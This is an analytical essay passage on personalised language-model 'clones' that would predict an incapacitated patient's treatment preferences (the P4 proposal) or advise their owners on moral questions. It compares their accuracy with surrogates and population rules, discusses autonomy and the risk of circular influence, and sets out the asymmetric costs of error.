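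Records of behaviour don't always show why a person acted as they did. A man who gives nothing to charity may be mean or may have nothing left after the rent, and a developer can't tell which from his bank statement without also knowing what he could afford. The same act can also result from different kinds of reasoning. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, criticise psychologists for treating every choice to save the larger group as a sign of consequentialist thinking, when people could make that choice through another kind of reasoning, by mistake or at random. A clone trained on acts alone would have the same difficulty, as does a model of kidney allocation choices when people favour the same patient for different reasons.

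The training target should therefore depend on what the clone is meant to predict. If the developer wants to know whether Ruth will condemn a colleague for keeping a double refund, he needs her statements about similar conduct and should score the clone against what she says. Predicting whether she will return one herself requires records of what she has done when she stood to lose something, and he should score the clone against her actions.

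The study of 1,052 Americans comes closest to testing whether clones of real people can predict both what those people say is right and what they do. But it didn't compare how each person played a game with their own view of the right way to play it. When a clone predicted a player's choice incorrectly, the results therefore can't show whether it got the player's values wrong, or got them right and wrongly predicted that the player would act on them.

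## Letting a personal model speak for a patient or advise its owner

When a patient is unconscious, someone else has to work out what she would have chosen. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped, leaving her brain badly damaged from lack of oxygen. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition. She never wrote an advance directive, a document stating which treatments a person would accept or refuse. Her husband and parents disagree strongly about whether she would want to be kept alive.

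When a patient can't make a treatment decision, doctors often ask relatives for a "substituted judgement", which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. Earp and colleagues propose that a digital clone could help. Some treatment choices are moral questions for many people, such as whether to prolong a life without consciousness or how much care to expect from their children.

### Population data and personal data

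In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor based on population data. Researchers would ask many people what treatment they would want in various imagined illnesses. A statistical program would estimate a patient's wishes from the answers of people with similar characteristics, such as age, gender and religion. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) lists the three roles that Rid and Wendler envisioned for the predictor. Doctors and relatives could discuss the prediction, follow it unless a relative objects, or follow it unless they have a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values.

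This predictor resembles a demographic clone, and critics objected that a woman's age and religion are not her reasons for wanting a treatment. Rid and Wendler helped propose the Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, which would instead learn from what she has written and chosen herself. Developers would fine-tune a language model on her emails, posts, medical records and answers to health questionnaires, or on her choices in games that make her trade one value against another. If there were too little of this material, her relatives could answer questions about her. The model would estimate which treatment she would want, how she would want others to decide for her, and how certain she was.

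In 2024, using a personal model to speak for a patient was only a proposal. Earp and colleagues knew of no work, apart from their own informal experiments, that had used a language model to infer treatment preferences. They relied on studies of other preferences, such as film ratings, and on the Dennett model, which could pass for Dennett without predicting his views.

### How often relatives are right

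Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review of 16 studies. In these studies, patients said what they would want in hypothetical situations, for example if their heart stopped during a coma from which they were unlikely to wake. The relative or friend who would decide for each patient separately predicted the patient's answers. Across 2,595 pairs and about 19,500 predictions, these surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than those the law would appoint.

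Newer figures are similar. In the studies collected by *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, the median agreement between patients and surrogates was 71%. The evidence on whether talking helps is mixed. Two small studies in that collection found that surrogates were more accurate after discussing the patient's wishes or hearing the patient discuss them. Shalowitz and colleagues found no such benefit, and *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites evidence that conversations mainly make partners less likely to answer "I don't know". According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, errors also occur because people can't entirely put their own wishes aside when they decide for a partner.

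Relatives look worse when compared with the majority baseline. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* tested 200 pairs on hypothetical strokes. The last column below comes from the patients' own answers to three of the four questions.

| Choice | Surrogates correct | Most common answer for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Clot-removal procedure or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
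| Taking part in a standard clinical trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

On all three questions, predicting the most common answer for every patient would have been more accurate than asking the people who knew them. Agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.02 to 0.18 across the four questions. Earp and colleagues' claim that surrogates do hardly better than chance is therefore too harsh if chance means a coin flip, but about right for questions like these.

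Shalowitz and colleagues tested a simple rule, which predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and doesn't want it otherwise. In the scenarios where both could be compared, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Because a rule that uses no information about the patient herself can be as accurate as her family, a clone could be more accurate than her family without having learned anything about her.

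### The first predictors

Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and colleagues built the first predictor based on machine learning, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). Starke and Jox had earlier doubted that a P4 could work. The team used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model had only demographic data, another had information likely to be in medical records, and a third had more about the person's preferences. Accuracy reached 70.6%, and all three models predicted more accurately than the participants' partners did.

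The demographic model also beat the partners, so the result doesn't show that personal data are necessary. The 70.6% would also mean little if always predicting the most common answer scored nearly as high. The P4's proposers cite the system as "P4-like", but its builders call it a Patient Preference Predictor, and it is not a language model fine-tuned on anyone's writing.

Tests with language models are further from real patients. *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* used a statistical formula to simulate the choices of 605 patients between kidney transplants that differed in waiting time and in how long the kidney would work well. GPT-4 predicted a held-out choice correctly 75.5% of the time from one earlier choice and 78.2% from three. This shows that GPT-4 can partly recover the weights in such a formula. A real patient may use a threshold or have a reason that the formula leaves out,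 as many people did in the interviews about allocating kidneys.

The National University of Singapore, where several of the proposers work, is developing a P4. It uses a person's responses to scenarios to learn how much she cares about longevity, comfort, independence and being a burden. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, but doesn't state the number of participants, a baseline, or whether participants made their choices before seeing the system's suggestions.

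Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) report in *Patient preference predictors revisited* that no hospital had adopted a preference predictor by late 2025, 18 years after the first proposal. They blame the design of the proposed systems, which produce a few general preferences, as an advance directive does, while doctors in neurological intensive care have to make specific decisions under time pressure as a patient's condition changes.

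### Beating the available alternative

Earp and colleagues argued in 2024 that a P4 need only be "somewhat more accurate" than relatives to be useful. This is a reasonable starting point for an unconscious patient, because nobody can ask her what she wants and the doctor must still decide whether to treat her. If her family would be right 68% of the time and the clone 72%, a doctor who ignored the clone because it is often wrong would be relying on relatives who are wrong more often.

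Several critics replied that a small advantage might not justify building the models, training staff and protecting private messages. Nikola Biller-Andorno and her colleagues added that a model meant for questioning relatives' judgements or settling their disputes should clearly outperform the relatives. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, their reply to the critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) concede that the case for a P4 is strongest if it is much more accurate than relatives. They also point out that a model only as accurate as relatives would help patients who have no relatives, and might ease the burden of deciding for those who do.

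A second opinion can also be useful without being more accurate than the first. Suppose a daughter and a clone each predict a man's choice between two treatments correctly 68% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree in about 56% of cases, and when they do, they will be right 82% of the time:

0.68² ÷ (0.68² + 0.32²) = 0.82

When they disagree, they are equally likely to be right, but the doctor at least knows to look for more evidence. The gain would be smaller in practice, because both may be wrong about a patient with unusual wishes.

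It is less clear that a P4 would be much more accurate than relatives. Earp and colleagues (2026) cite the interviews with 1,052 Americans to suggest that 85% accuracy may be achievable, and they compare this favourably with surrogates. But the 85% is normalised accuracy, while the surrogates' 68% is plain accuracy. The clones' plain accuracy was 69% in the current version of the interview study. Even the 69% isn't directly comparable with the surrogates' figure, because the questions were different and many had more than two possible answers.

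Patients also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% changed their end-of-life preferences in ways that were hard to predict. A clone built from what a man wrote in good health may correctly describe what he wanted then but be wrong about what he would want after two years of illness.

### Reading the patient's own words

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the P4 fails whether or not the patient left relevant evidence. Suppose a woman once wrote to a friend that she would never want to live on a feeding tube. Her family should read the message itself, because they can see when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking. Fine-tuning mixes the message with everything else she wrote and loses that context. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will fall back on patterns in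 its general training data. Its answers will then be much like the population predictor's, but in her style, so her family can't easily tell that they aren't based on her own views.

Marchegiani's alternative, a Patient Preference Retriever, would search a patient's messages and posts for relevant statements. It would show them word for word, with their date and source, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment. The family and doctors would decide how much each statement matters.

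In reply to a related criticism, Earp and colleagues say that a P4 could give reasons for its predictions. For example, it might cite a 1990 email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, like his friend's father after a stroke. But language models can invent such details, so someone would have to find the email and check it, which is what the retriever would do in the first place.

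A P4 might still be useful because many patients leave evidence that is relevant but not decisive. A woman may never have mentioned feeding tubes but have written a hundred times about her grandmother's care, her religion and her dislike of depending on others. No single message would settle the matter, but a model might combine them better than a tired relative could. So far there is little evidence for this. In HugAgent, an interview about one policy helped only slightly in predicting judgements about another. The long interviews with Americans improved predictions of social and moral attitudes by only about four percentage points over predictions from demographic facts. Unless a P4 does better on treatment choices, the retriever seems the safer tool, although it too depends on a model to decide which statements are relevant and which side they support.

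### Predicting a refusal is not refusing

Even a perfect prediction might not respect a patient's autonomy, her right to decide about her own care. Funer and Hempeler draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who held that an advance directive is more than evidence of what someone would choose, because writing it is itself a choice. Similarly, knowing for certain how your brother would vote doesn't entitle you to fill in his ballot. Funer and Hempeler therefore rank a patient's explicit instructions above any prediction, and want developers to put at least as much effort into helping people write them as into predicting their choices.

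The P4's proposers agree about the ranking. They want the model for patients who left no instructions, or whose instructions don't cover what happened. They add that few people complete directives despite decades of encouragement, and cite a review that found no evidence that such planning influences end-of-life decisions. They also ask why a model should meet a higher standard than a relative. If a daughter remembers that her father refused ventilation but never learned why, doctors would still take her report seriously.

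Some people would object to the method whatever it predicted, for example because they don't want anyone to infer their wishes from social media. Its proposers answer that use should be voluntary and that patients should choose which data to include. Relatives also want a say. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported the idea of a predictor, but they commonly felt that they themselves should determine how decisions are made, rather than the patient's preferences.

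Another problem is deciding what the model should predict. Earp and colleagues now accept the philosopher Ben Schwan's argument that it should identify the treatment most consistent with a patient's values, even if she would actually have refused it. Their example is someone who would refuse an intravenous drug only because of a morbid fear of needles. This goal makes the P4 harder to test. Researchers can ask healthy people what they would choose and compare their answers with the model's, or study patients shortly before they lose capacity. But if a patient refused the drug because of the needles and the model selected it, researchers would record an error even though the proposers would consider the model correct. Someone would have to decide case by case which of her answers expressed her values, which would make it too easy for a developer to excuse wrong predictions.

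### The "digital twin"

Earp and colleagues liken the P4 to a "digital psychological twin". In engineering, a digital twin is a computer model of a physical object, such as a turbine, that is kept up to date by sensors. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, note that a car's dashboard display counts as a digital twin if it updates from the car's sensors, but a three-dimensional model of the car does not, however precise it is. A language model trained on old emails is more like the three-dimensional model, because it doesn't update as the person changes.

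They consider three readings of the phrase as applied to a person. The behaviourist reading requires the model's answers to resemble the person's closely enough that she, or people who know her, could recognise them as something she might say. The representational reading concerns what happens inside the model, and the phenomenal reading concerns inner experience. They conclude that current systems meet none of the three.

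Even the behaviourist reading sets the wrong standard for predicting judgements. Annoni and colleagues don't require such a twin to give the answer the person would give in a particular situation, because people's own answers vary too much. A model could therefore count as a twin on this reading and still often be wrong about which treatment a patient would choose. The Peter Singer chatbot sounded like Singer to people who knew him, but it conceded a point he would have defended.

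A grieving husband might treat the model's answer as his wife's own decision. Earp and colleagues recognise that a confident tone could give the prediction too much weight, and suggest that the P4's output include how uncertain the prediction is. He would be less likely to mistake "She would probably refuse, 65%" for her own words than a fluent paragraph in the first person. The term "digital clone" exaggerates the model's likeness to the person as much as "digital twin" does.

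### A clone as moral adviser

A healthy person could also consult her own clone. Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggest in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* that a model trained on a person's writing or other information about her could act as her moral adviser. Earlier proposals for such advisers either built in a fixed set of values or relied on users to describe their own. This adviser would infer her values from past and present data and follow them as they change. It could show her what she seems to care about and help her think about the kind of person she wants to become. Giubilini and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't yet clear whether language models can do this.

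A clone that advises its owner has to improve on the owner's own thinking, whereas a P4 speaks for a patient who can't answer. If the clone correctly predicts that she will think it wrong to read her son's messages, it has told her something she could have worked out by thinking for a minute. To be useful, it has to offer more than the prediction. It might remind her that she was furious when her own mother read her diary, or that last year she told a friend it was fine to read a child's messages. She can check these reminders, and the clone can give them without predicting her verdict.

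### When the prediction changes the judgement

Once someone has read her clone's answer, she may adopt it. Her agreement then no longer shows that the clone predicted her judgement, because it may have caused it. Suppose a question has two answers, and the clone predicts the one she would have given on her own with probability *a*. When it predicts the other, she switches to it with probability *s*. The share of questions on which they end up agreeing is

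*a* + (1 − *a*) × *s*

If the clone is right 70% of the time and she adopts half of its mistakes, they agree on 85% of questions. They also agree on 85% if the clone is right only 50% of the time and she adopts 70% of its mistakes. An accurate clone and a persuasive one can therefore have the same agreement rate, so it matters when the participants in Singapore gave their answers.

Researchers can avoid the problem by recording her answer before she sees the clone's. To measure the clone's influence as well, they could show her its real answer on a random half of the questions and the opposite answer on the rest. With the first clone above, she would agree with 85% of the real answers and 65% of the reversed ones. The two rates add up to 1 + *s*, so *s* is 0.5, and the first equation then gives *a* = 0.7. This calculation assumes that real and reversed answers influence her equally. The researchers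 would also be deceiving her about her own views, which is hard to justify outside low-stakes questions with a full explanation afterwards. The clone's influence could be strong, because many Swedish participants defended moral positions they had never taken.

The problem grows if the developer keeps training the clone on her latest judgements, because some of those will be mistakes that the clone made earlier and she adopted. The clone will then predict her better, and she may repeat herself more consistently, but nobody will have learned more about what she originally thought.

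But her new judgement may also be better considered than her old one. If the clone points out that she excuses in her brother what she condemns in her colleagues, and she changes her mind, the clone has done what Giubilini and colleagues hope for. Neither accuracy nor agreement can then measure its success. A more useful test would be whether she still holds the new view months later, can defend it without the clone, and would have rejected an equally fluent argument for the opposite view.

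Even when a patient is unconscious, her relatives can adopt her clone's answer as their own. A husband who isn't sure what his wife wanted may read the prediction and begin to remember conversations that fit it. His agreement is then not independent of the prediction, so the 82% calculated above no longer applies. Doctors should therefore ask relatives what the patient would have wanted before showing them the prediction.

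Circularity also affects a proposal by Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style to let a P4 draft an advance directive, which the person would edit and approve while she still can. Once she signs it, the directive is her own choice rather than a prediction, which answers Funer and Hempeler's main objection. But if she accepts the suggested answers without much thought, her signature will give the clone's guesses the authority of her considered wishes. To reduce this risk, she could answer the most important questions herself before she sees the draft.

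### What a wrong answer costs

| Use | What the clone has to improve on | If it is wrong | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking for a patient with relatives | Relatives' predictions, and a simple population rule | Unwanted treatment or an unwanted death | Relatives and doctors, sometimes too late |
| Speaking for a patient without relatives | The population rule, and doctors' view of her interests | The same | Doctors only |
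| Drafting an advance directive | A blank form | Instructions she doesn't really endorse | The person, until she loses capacity |
| Advising its owner | Her own reflection | A judgement she wouldn't otherwise have made | The owner, if she notices |

For a patient, overall accuracy isn't enough, because the two possible mistakes may differ greatly in cost. Let *q* be the probability that she would want treatment to stop. If stopping against her wishes is *k* times as bad as continuing against them, stopping is the better choice only when

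*q* > *k* ÷ (*k* + 1)

If wrongly stopping treatment is nine times as bad as wrongly continuing it, the probability that the patient would want to stop has to exceed 90%. Shalowitz and colleagues cite a survey in which 75% of 1,311 American adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. To justify stopping, the clone would need personal evidence strong enough to raise the probability from 75% to over 90%. For someone who dreads years of unwanted treatment as much as an early death, *k* is 1 and 50% is enough. The clone therefore also has to predict how bad the patient considers each mistake.

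This calculation works only if the clone's probabilities are trustworthy. Clones in the American study gave well-calibrated probabilities for survey answers, but a developer would have to show the same for treatment choices before anyone relied on them.

A moral adviser's mistakes usually do much less harm, and its owner can reject them, but she may consult it far more often. If she asks it 200 questions a year, gets wrong answers to 20% of them and adopts half of those, 20 of her judgements will change each year. These changes are likely to be in the same direction, because clones' answers tend to vary less than people's, so an adviser will often predict that an unusual person holds a more common view. A woman who thinks, unlike most people around her, that eating meat is seriously wrong could repeatedly get answers from her clone that are a little more tolerant than her own, and gradually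 come to agree with them.
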